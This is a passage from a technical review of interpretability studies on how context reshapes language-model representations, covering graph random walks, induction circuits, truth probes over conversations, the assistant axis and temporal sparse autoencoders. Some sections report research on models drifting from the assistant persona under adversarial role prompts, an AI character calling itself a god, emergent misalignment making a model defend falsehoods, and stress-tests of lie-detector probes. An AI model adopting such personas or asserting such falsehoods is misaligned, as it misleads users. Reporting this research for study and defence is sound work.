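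Park and colleagues found the same result with rings and hexagonal grids, and in other Llama and Gemma 2 models. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as one might expect of two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. Park and colleagues concluded that models can reorganise their representations to fit meanings that come only from the context. This is the most direct evidence so far for the rewriting view.

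### Dirichlet energy

A picture can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the activations fit the graph:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This sum, called the Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbours have similar activations. Suppose three words form a line, apple–car–water, and each activation is a single number. If the values are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2, counting each edge once. If "car" and "water" exchange values, the energy rises to 4 + 1 = 5.

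The energy would also be zero if all the words had the same activation. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with standardised activations, and the results were similar but noisier. They proved that if a set of vectors minimises the energy without all being the same, its first two principal components reproduce the graph's spectral embedding, a standard way to draw a graph on a plane. The match in Llama was close for grids and rings (cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95) and weaker for hexagonal grids (about 0.75).

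As the context grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first learns the layout and then uses it to predict. The order fits that account, but some other process could also lower the energy and raise accuracy at slightly different times.

They considered copying as an alternative. A model that remembers which words followed which can give a valid answer as soon as the current word has occurred before. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the probability of this after l words is

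1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

If Llama were copying from a word's earlier occurrence, its accuracy should follow the probability that the word has already appeared. For a graph of 25 words, that probability is already 87% after 50 words of context. Llama's accuracy on a 25-word grid and a 50-word ring rose slowly at first and then faster, which matched neither this curve nor a similar one that requires two earlier occurrences. Park and colleagues therefore rejected copying as an explanation.

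However, the formula assumes perfect copying, and attention heads that copy imperfectly could improve along a different curve. On large hexagonal grids, Llama did worse than a perfect copier would. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, used similar curves on the same task, but only to show when copying becomes possible.

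### Days of the week in a new order

Unlike the grid words, the days of the week are already strongly related, and earlier research had found that language models arrange their representations in a circle. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a new ring, where no day was next to its usual neighbours, and gave Llama pairs of neighbouring days from that ring.

At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, and the energy fell in those components. The model's predictions also followed the ordinary week at first, but this soon faded, and with more context the model predicted neighbours on the new ring.

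The old arrangement survived, and the context added a new one alongside it. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may not match how much each direction affects the answer. In this case, the model's answers agreed with the lower-ranked components.

### Arditi's reply

In a random walk, the next word is always a neighbour of the current one. Any word that has followed "apple" before is therefore a correct answer the next time "apple" appears, and an induction circuit finds exactly those words. Arditi (2026) argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama solves the task this way and that the grid is a byproduct.

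Arditi first reproduced the main result, with an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly a thousand words. The next step was to rank all 1,024 heads in the model by how strongly they behaved like induction heads and like previous-token heads (the heads that supply an induction circuit with the preceding word). Arditi then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the projection |
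|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Gone |

Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left accuracy at about 0.85. Switching off just the top four induction heads lowered it to about 0.60, and switching off just the top two previous-token heads lowered it even more. Guessing at random among the 16 words would score 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average.

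The most informative result came from switching off the induction heads, which left the grid in place but cut accuracy by more than half. The grid alone therefore isn't enough for good predictions. The result for previous-token heads is harder to interpret. Switching them off both removes the grid and disables the induction circuit, so the result would look the same whether or not the model used the grid.

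Accuracy also kept rising with more context when the top induction heads were turned off, but it levelled off when the previous-token heads were turned off. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32, or some other mechanism that needs the previous word, may explain the continued rise.

### How mixing neighbours produces a map

Arditi's explanation for the grid starts with what a previous-token head adds. At each occurrence of "bird", it adds information about the word before, which is always one of bird's neighbours. Averaged over many occurrences, the activation for "bird" then contains "bird" itself plus an average of its neighbours:

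new eᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i)

A ring of six words shows the effect of this mixing. Suppose the words start with vectors e₁ to e₆, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. After mixing, word 1 becomes e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₆, and word 2 becomes e₂ + ½e₁ + ½e₃. Their dot product is ½ + ½ = 1, and each has a squared length of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, so their cosine similarity is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Words 1 and 3 share only ½e₂, so their similarity is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Words 1 and 4 share nothing, so their similarity is still 0.

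| Steps apart on the ring | Cosine before mixing | Cosine after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Similarity now falls with distance on the ring, although each word received information only about its immediate neighbours. The Dirichlet energy also falls. The six neighbouring pairs account for 40% of the total squared distance between all pairs of words before mixing and 20% afterwards. A low Dirichlet energy therefore doesn't show that a model has inferred the graph's shape.

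Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, arranged on a grid. The first two principal components showed a shapeless cloud before mixing and a clear grid after one round.

The individual activations in Llama also looked like mixtures. When "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and when it followed "egg", between those for "egg" and "math". So at least part of the grid comes from the averaging, because the average for "math" can lie among all its neighbours even if each activation is shifted towards only one of them.

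Arditi points out several limits of this explanation. A real attention head transforms the previous word's activation before adding it, which discards most of the information in that activation. A real model also has many heads and layers, while the toy version mixes activations only once. The biggest problem is that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words.

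Better averages can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens once the text was long enough. The delay may instead arise because other heads attend to earlier occurrences of the same word. Each of those occurrences has a neighbour mixed into its activation, so the word's activation would include more neighbours as the text grew. Arditi cites theoretical work in which a similar mixing process runs across both layers and context, but did not test it.

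The reply also covers only the four-by-four grid, where copying pairs of words is enough. In other settings, context can override a word's usual meaning, and induction circuits may not explain those cases.

### Whether the grid affects predictions

"Byproduct" may be too strong, because changing the grid components changes the model's answers. In a small test, Park and colleagues took the activation of the last word in a walk and moved it along the first two components to the average position of a different word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, or 68% when they moved the activation along three components. The figure was 17% with no change and 16% with a random vector.

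Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the grid from the activations instead of moving a word within it. Ransome did this by deleting a three-dimensional subspace that held most of the grid across ten different walks. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. Accuracy was 28% with 32 attention heads switched off, and deleting the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome calls these copy heads, but the accuracies match those Arditi found for previous-token heads. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads contribute to the task.

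These results show that the model uses information in the components, but that information need not be a map. The components are the directions in which the 16 words differ most, so they also help to tell the words apart. Moving an activation along them may partly turn "apple" into "rock", and an induction head would then look up what followed "rock". Deleting them would make the words easier to confuse. The random subspace is a weak control because three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain almost none of the difference between words. Deleting three other directions that separate the words equally well would be a fairer comparison.

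Another of Ransome's results supports Arditi's neighbour-mixing explanation. The grid appeared in nearly the same subspace in every walk when the words kept their places, but in barely overlapping subspaces when the same words were rearranged. Neighbour mixing predicts this because it makes a word's activation depend on its neighbours. A general-purpose map that the model fills in with the words in the context would not need to change subspace when those words were rearranged.

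### Using the layout for another task

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use the layout for anything besides continuing the walk. They used OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, with words arranged on grids and on straight lines.

The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, it was at the start of the model's own response, and the model continued it. In the other, it was in the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word. The models reliably named a neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, and longer walks did not help. Their activations reflected the layout about equally well in both versions, and if anything slightly better in the second.

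Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning present but not available for use. An induction circuit would also produce this result. When the model continues the walk directly, the current position holds the latest word, which an induction head can match to its earlier occurrences. When formatting tokens and the start of a reply come in between, the current position holds something else, so the head has nothing suitable to match.

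The second experiment used a task that Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling. After the walk, the prompt included up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The two words in such a pair are never next to each other in the walk, so copying a neighbour gives the wrong answer.

All the open models did poorly. Their best results, on the four-by-four grid, were about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules, which is not far above guessing. For the one-step rule, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, only eight words have a word two steps below them, and the examples used six of these along with their answers. That leaves four of the sixteen words, one of which is the word in the question, so guessing among the other three would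 also be right a third of the time.

Some of the models scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations reflected the layout less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk. The models therefore seem to represent the layout mainly within the walk and to carry it over only weakly to later mentions of the same words. Neighbour mixing would have this effect, because the words before a later mention are no longer its neighbours on the grid.

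Four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored near 100% once the prompt described the grid explicitly. The scores give little evidence about internal maps, because Lepori and colleagues could not inspect these models' activations and the models could also have reconstructed the layout in their written reasoning. Current models may well do better.

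### Demonstrations from other layouts

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, reported a way to make models use the layout more (*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*). They gave models up to 32 complete demonstrations before the real question. Each demonstration had its own walk, examples of the rule (move two steps to the right) and a correct answer. The words, all names of fruits, had different places in each demonstration, so the model could not copy the answer from one to the next.

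More demonstrations raised accuracy in three Qwen3 models and on all five types of graph that Matsutani and colleagues tested. Demonstrations helped even when their graphs differed in shape from the graph in the question.

Demonstrations did not make the layout clearer. A probe trained to tell which words were neighbours worked equally well with and without them, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. But probes trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, which suggests that the layout had moved to different directions in activation space. Matsutani and colleagues also report that the average activation shifted almost at right angles to the layout. This is weaker evidence, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

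To test whether the models used the layout, they erased it from the activations of the walk and compared the damage with the damage from erasing an unrelated subspace of the same size. The extra damage to the correct answer was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations. The words in the examples of the rule also reflected the layout better, the opposite of the weakness that Lepori and colleagues found.

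So a model sometimes uses these representations, and the right context can make it rely on them more. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from this. Matsutani and colleagues say that other factors contribute, such as learning to rule out candidate answers. They also found that demonstrations shifted attention from the rule towards the walk, which could mean that the model was using the layout or that it was copying more effectively. Whenever the walk goes right twice in a row, the correct answer appears exactly two places after the word in question, where an attention head could find it.

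### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?* (May 2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues returned to the original task and argued that Llama-3.1-8B uses both mechanisms, inferring the graph's structure and copying. They arranged 16 words in a grid with 24 edges and in a ring with 16 edges, then mixed 100-token segments from random walks on the two graphs in varying proportions.

Their first argument uses the log-odds equation from Bigelow and colleagues, with a penalty for complexity added to the starting belief b:

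b = b₀ − λ · C

Here C is the number of bits needed to list a graph's edges, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted λ was positive, so Llama needed more evidence to follow the grid than to follow the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues say that induction heads would treat both graphs alike and give a λ of about zero.

But copying also takes longer on a denser graph. In a long walk, every step from one word to a particular neighbour is equally common. The grid has 48 such steps, counting both directions, and the ring has 32. After 480 words, a given step has occurred about 10 times on the grid and 15 times on the ring, so the grid needs 1.5 times as much text to give a model the same number of examples to copy. The effect on accuracy may be smaller, because the model only has to predict one valid neighbour. Copying curves for both graphs, like those that Kapl and colleagues drew, would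 show how large a difference in accuracy to expect.

With only two graphs, λ can't separate the effect of complexity from that of any other difference between them. In one of the two vocabulary conditions, the fit also stopped at the lowest b₀ the search allowed, which makes the λ estimate for that condition unreliable, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues acknowledge.

They also found that the larger the share of ring text, the longer the text Llama needed to follow the grid. They say that copying can't explain this, but a text that is half ring contains only half as many grid steps as an all-grid text of the same length, so any mechanism that learns from those steps, including copying, will need a longer text.

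The second argument concerns the activations. When the prompt was half grid and half ring, both structures appeared in the principal components, in separate subspaces at right angles to each other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues expected copying to produce a single blend instead. Neighbour mixing can in fact produce two separate structures. Take seven words with unrelated vectors and two rings, A–B–C–D–E–F–G and A–C–E–G–B–D–F. If each word's vector gains the average of its four neighbours, two from each ring, the principal components are as follows:

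| Components | Share of the variation | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 61% | The first ring |
| Third and fourth | 31% | The second ring |
| Fifth and sixth | 8% | Neither ring in order |

These two rings fit together unusually neatly, and a grid and a ring with the same words may not separate as cleanly. Still, the example shows that separate subspaces count as evidence against copying only if someone has checked what mixing would produce for the same graphs.

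The energy measurements do not support the argument either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used a normalised Dirichlet energy, which should also fall as neighbours become more alike. It rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, but the rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so the safest reading is that nothing changed. Unrelated vectors would score about 1.07, so neighbours were already more alike than chance in the short contexts, as one would expect from previous-token heads, which are active from the start.

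### Patching and steering between graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They made 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. They replaced the ring prompt's activation at the final word with the grid prompt's, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved from the word's ring neighbours to its grid neighbours. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the preference matched the grid prompt. The shift was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

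The transfer at layer 30 of 32 may have moved little besides the finished prediction, as with Chaeha Kim's patch near the last layer. The result at layer 16 is more interesting, but an induction circuit could have found the grid neighbours by that layer.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by looking only at grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. In the late layers, the patch favoured these words too. But the patched activation came from the grid prompt, where these words had appeared next to the final word many times. An induction circuit could have copied them there, and the patch would have carried the result into the ring prompt.

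To steer the model, they subtracted the ring mean from the grid mean and added the resulting vector to new ring prompts. At five times its normal size, the vector recovered 0.449 of the difference between the two preferences, compared with 0.087 at its normal size. A random vector of the same length and a vector built from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

A single direction therefore carries some information about which graph the text came from, but it may not represent the graph's shape. Inner words occur twice as often as corner words in a grid walk, while all words are equally common on a ring. If the words kept the same positions across prompts, a vector that made the inner words more likely would favour grid neighbours on average, and neither control would detect this. The vector also had much less influence on particular neighbours that had not appeared in the prompt, which Kowalyshyn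 and colleagues take as a sign that local copying remains important.

Llama may still use both mechanisms, but these experiments don't separate them. Shorter walks could, because some neighbouring words would not yet have appeared next to each other in either order. An induction circuit would have no earlier example of those pairs to copy, but a model with a map of the grid should still give those neighbours a higher probability than words on the far side of the grid.

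## Measurements over conversations and long texts

People have long conversations with language models more often than they give them random walks on a grid. To measure how these conversations affect a model's representations, a researcher can fit a direction in activation space once, keep it fixed, and use it to score the same questions at different points in a conversation. If the scores change, either the representations have changed or the direction never measured what the researcher thought it did.

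### A direction for factuality

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied this method to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes/no questions on general topics, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" as its own reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. They then trained a logistic regression to separate correct replies from incorrect ones. The regression's score, φ, rises as an activation moves in the "factual" direction.

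Supplying both replies shows how the model represents an answer it would never give. The summary measure is a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, incorrect answer)]

If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, the question subtracts 2. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

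A direction fitted this way may track something that only tends to accompany truth. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples, including a reply that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After these three turns, Gemma answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly, down from 99.0%, and the margin also became negative. A direction fitted to ethical questions flipped as well, and both results held in Qwen3 14B. The original direction had apparently captured which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one.

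Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the true answer as factual. They used this direction for their main results.

With this control, the new direction can separate the truth from what the instructions call for, because people playing opposite day say false things without believing them. However, it may not separate the truth from what the current speaker sincerely believes, because those two agree whether or not the game is being played.

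### Conversations that flip the margin

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations into Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with a language model about whether it is conscious. The other was a script written by a language model, in which an AI character praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At each turn, the researchers tested general questions and questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences).

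The margin for general questions stayed positive throughout. For questions about the topic, it became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions about | No context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
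| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", were supposed to be independent of context. But accuracy on them fell by more than a quarter after the conversation in which the model calls itself a god, so the effect extended beyond questions about chakras.

The probe's classification of general questions stayed stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer to analyse by how well the probe classified those questions, including after the conversations. But in a separate analysis by layer, the pattern appeared as soon as the probe worked reliably, about a third of the way through the model, and continued through the later layers. The evidence also comes from only a handful of conversations, and the accuracy figures for consciousness could have come from as few as 22 questions.

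Several variations help to show what causes the flip:

- When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as they could, the margin flipped in a similar way. The model does not have to have written the replies.
- In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side Gemma was playing.
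- After a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had asked the model to write, the margin hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had more effect, but still much less than the conversations.
- At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers without fully recovering.
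- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a weaker version of the flip, and the 4-billion one showed little change.

The effect of steering also depended on the preceding conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, fitted just before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Pushing activations along it made Gemma say "yes" more often without context and after the consciousness conversation, but made it say "no" more often after the chakras conversation. Because this direction comes from a different position in the text, the test does not show that the factuality direction affects answers.

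### What the flip means

One interpretation is that the conversation changes what the model represents as true, which would be a clear case of context rewriting a representation. However, the margin reverses whenever the speaker changes in the two-sided argument, which counts against a lasting change. The partial recovery after one turn of self-criticism also counts against it.

Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit role-play better. In their view, the model infers from the conversation which character is speaking, and the direction follows what that character would assert. This would explain why the margin changes with the speaker in the argument. It would also explain why a story matters less, since the model is still speaking as the assistant when it writes about people in the sun.

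Copying could produce some of the same results, because the model's side of both conversations contains claims about the topic that attention heads could retrieve when a related question comes up. Copying from anywhere in the text would not make the margin alternate during the argument, since both sides' claims are there by then, but heads that attend more to the current speaker's earlier statements would. The experiments can't distinguish such heads from a more general representation of a role, because the questions are about topics the speaker has already discussed.

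The probe may also have been measuring something other than factuality all along. The opposite-day control rules out that it tracked the answer an explicit instruction calls for, but it could have tracked something else. Two later studies examined other possibilities using characters with false beliefs.

### Characters with false beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin. They trained a truth probe on plain true and false statements, then applied it to false claims the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false claims the character would have rejected.

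The model followed the instruction to play a character, giving the character's identity in every test, but the probe's scores changed very little. For all 15 characters, false claims that the character would have believed scored only slightly higher than other false claims and did not reach the region of true statements. Adding up to 32 biographical questions and answers to the prompt had a similarly small effect.

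Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger shift in probe scores with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful examples makes it misbehave much more broadly. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Training the model to imitate historical characters raised the scores of their beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time.

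These results seem to conflict with the flip in Gemma. A likely reason is that Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character without discussing the claims, whereas the chakras conversation kept returning to the subject of the questions. The position of the claims is unlikely to be the reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether they put the claims in the user's message or in the model's own reply. One could test the first explanation by asking Gemma, after the chakras conversation, about superstitions that the conversation never mentioned. If the margin flipped for those too, copying earlier statements would be a poor explanation.

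von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked directly at what probes measure. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, including Gemma 3 27B, which answered questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the true and the false response after the same instruction to play the character, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the instruction. Many of eight earlier probes failed.

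To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built tests that set truth against three properties that usually go with it:

- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to express that belief.
- **Compliance.** The model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

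Every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, with some answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests and also did best on the characters' responses.

So even while the model plays someone who disagrees with the ordinary assistant, one direction still matches the assistant's answers. This makes it less likely that adopting a role erases the representation of the facts, and it supports the idea that a probe can flip because it learned the wrong property. The flip in Gemma might still have another cause, because von Klinski and colleagues used short prompts instead of long conversations. Applying their probe to the chakras conversation would be the most direct test.

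Context can also rotate the direction that best separates true statements from false ones without making them harder to separate. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that added context changed this direction by different amounts in different layers and generally moved true and false statements further apart. Relevant context mostly changed the representation more than random context did. When context rotates the direction but widens the separation, a new probe trained with that context can separate true from false more easily, even if the old probe does worse.

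### A probe frozen after the first answer

Some changes over a conversation have simpler causes than a role. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked several models short factual questions and varied the user's next message. Asking again or agreeing with the model almost never corrected a mistake, but supplying the right answer often did. Among 81 mistakes by Qwen2.5-7B that remained after the question was repeated once, asking again through the fifth turn corrected two, asking in a fresh chat corrected none, and stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. On two of the question sets, 70% to 91% of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B repeated the user's words exactly, so copying is enough to explain this kind of correction.

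Tran also fitted a probe for correctness on the first answers and kept it fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when a wrong answer became right and fell when a right answer became wrong. But it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer, on 79 of 80 questions. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true. Alternatively, repeating an answer may raise the score whatever the answer is. The pattern held on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B but not in four other models, so it is more a warning about one probe than a general finding about conversations.

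Other measures of confidence moved differently in the same conversations. Qwen's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, while the probability it assigned to its own answer often rose.

### The assistant axis

If a conversation changes the role a model is playing, it should be possible to measure that change directly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did so in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

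1. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each.
2. For each role, they averaged the activations over the model's responses, leaving out responses that did not fit the role.
3. They averaged the activations from the model's ordinary answers to the same questions, and subtracted the average of the role vectors.

The assistant axis is a difference of means, like the usual steering vector. It is close to the main direction along which the roles vary, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. Adding it made the models more resistant to prompts that use a character to obtain harmful answers, and subtracting it made them more willing to say they had lived a human life or to give an invented name.

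Lu and colleagues then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each kind of subject. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks. They drifted from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The consciousness conversation that flipped the factuality margin is of this last kind.

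The drift depended mostly on the latest message. A regression using only the text of the user's last message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This resembles the coin-toss experiments, in which models seemed to re-estimate their answer from the text instead of carrying a running state forward. Earlier turns may still matter indirectly, because they shape the user's last message.

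Position on the axis may also partly reflect subject and tone. The same character replies differently about grief than about code, and the user's message predicts the subject well. Building the axis from roles that all answered the same questions removes much of this difference from the axis, but the difference remains when someone uses the axis to compare conversations.

Better evidence that the axis matters comes from an intervention that Lu and colleagues call activation capping. With v as the axis and τ as the lowest allowed position, it changes an activation h to

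h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Unlike ordinary steering, capping leaves an activation unchanged if it is already in the normal range. For example, if the direction v has length 1 and the threshold τ is 5, capping moves an activation at position 3 along v up to 5 but doesn't change one at position 7. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to character-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard tests.

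Drift away from the assistant does not always lead to harmful answers. When Qwen played a role in the first turn, its position relative to the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Drift can also be reversed by later turns. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information, but a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant's range, where it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

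The axis makes it more plausible that a change of role causes the factuality flip, but does not yet confirm this. A stronger test would measure the model's position on the axis and its factuality margin in the same conversation, then use capping to hold the model near the assistant end. If the margin no longer flipped, the change of role would be the likely cause.

### Straighter paths through activation space

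Factuality and role are directions that a researcher has to choose in advance. A different approach is to measure the shape of the path that activations take from one token to the next. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, did this with the base version of Gemma 2 27B. At each layer, they took the step vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ between neighbouring activations and computed the angle between successive steps:

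curvature = arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖))

The angle between consecutive steps is 0° on a straight path. It would be about 120° if the activations were unrelated vectors of equal length, because each step starts where the last one ended. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later one. The measure is based on the idea that a model can more easily predict where a straight path goes next.

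In ordinary prose, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the words made it much weaker. When the model read random walks on a grid of 36 words, the paths of short test walks became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the model increasingly favoured neighbouring words. Straightening had a correlation of 0.87 with how far the neighbours' scores exceeded those of other words, and 0.99 with the neighbours' scores alone. But each correlation rests on averages at only five context lengths, and almost any two quantities that rise with context would correlate strongly.

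Hosseini and colleagues argue against copying as an explanation because the results were nearly the same when the exact test walk had appeared once before. That comparison is weak, since the model had probably seen most of the individual steps many times either way. A harder version of the task is more informative. Each place on a hidden grid had four words with related meanings, and the researchers left some pairs of words out of the context. Gemma still favoured the missing neighbours, and the paths still became straighter. A model that can only copy exact pairs would fail this test, but a head that matches similar words could pass it. If "dog" and "cat" share a place and "bread" has followed "cat", such a head could promote "bread" after "dog".

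Mixing activations from earlier tokens into later ones can also straighten a path without any prediction. If every activation gained an equal copy of the one before it, the angle between successive steps along a path of unrelated activations would fall from 120° to 90°. Attention heads that attend to the previous token do something like this, but they also do it in shuffled text, so they can't account for all the straightening in ordinary prose.

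Straightening did not follow learning when the prompt contained separate examples. In a task with countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed text between question and answer became straighter with every example, but the path through the answer did not change. In riddles, the answer path was less straight after eight examples than with none. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for continuing a text and for applying a rule. For the tasks with short examples, they mainly analysed prompts that the model answered correctly, so they could not check whether paths are straighter when answers are right. They also did not intervene on the paths, so straightening in continuous text may be a result of good prediction rather than a cause of it.

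### Sparse autoencoders and the history of a text

Changes over a text also raise a problem for sparse autoencoders. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, start from what these tools minimise during training:

Σₜ ‖xₜ − D zₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at position t, D is the dictionary of features, and zₜ lists how strongly each feature is active. The penalty R discourages the use of many features. In Bayesian terms, a penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior probability. Since the penalties for different positions are added, the corresponding probabilities multiply:

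P(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × …

Probabilities multiply in this way when events are independent. The autoencoder therefore assumes that a river feature being active at one word doesn't make it more likely to be active at the next. It also assumes that about the same number of features are active at every position.

In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, directions from up to 100 preceding activations captured as much as 80% of the variance of the current activation. In a space of thousands of dimensions, 100 unrelated directions would capture only a few per cent. Describing the activations also took more dimensions later in a text.

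An autoencoder that wrongly assumes positions are independent can still be useful, because each activation already contains information from earlier text, which the autoencoder can find without looking at other positions. The assumption matters when there are too few features to describe everything in the activation. Training then does not favor features that persist from word to word, and similar activations can be assigned quite different features.

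Lubana and colleagues proposed an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

1. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and builds a code from a weighted average of the past. This is the predictable part.
2. The method subtracts that part from the activation.
3. A standard sparse encoder describes the remainder with a few features. This is the novel part.
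4. Training minimises the error of the two parts together, but the penalty for using many features applies only to the novel part.

The "predictable" part is what the attention layer can reproduce from earlier activations once it has the current one. The term is a slight overstatement, since this part isn't a forecast: the layer uses the current activation to decide which earlier ones to average.

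The researchers trained the method and three ordinary autoencoders on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction was about equally good. On web text, the error was 0.139 for the new method and between 0.139 and 0.19 for the others. To see what each code captured, Lubana and colleagues divided the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves, and compared them with the codes on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities:

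| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoders | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
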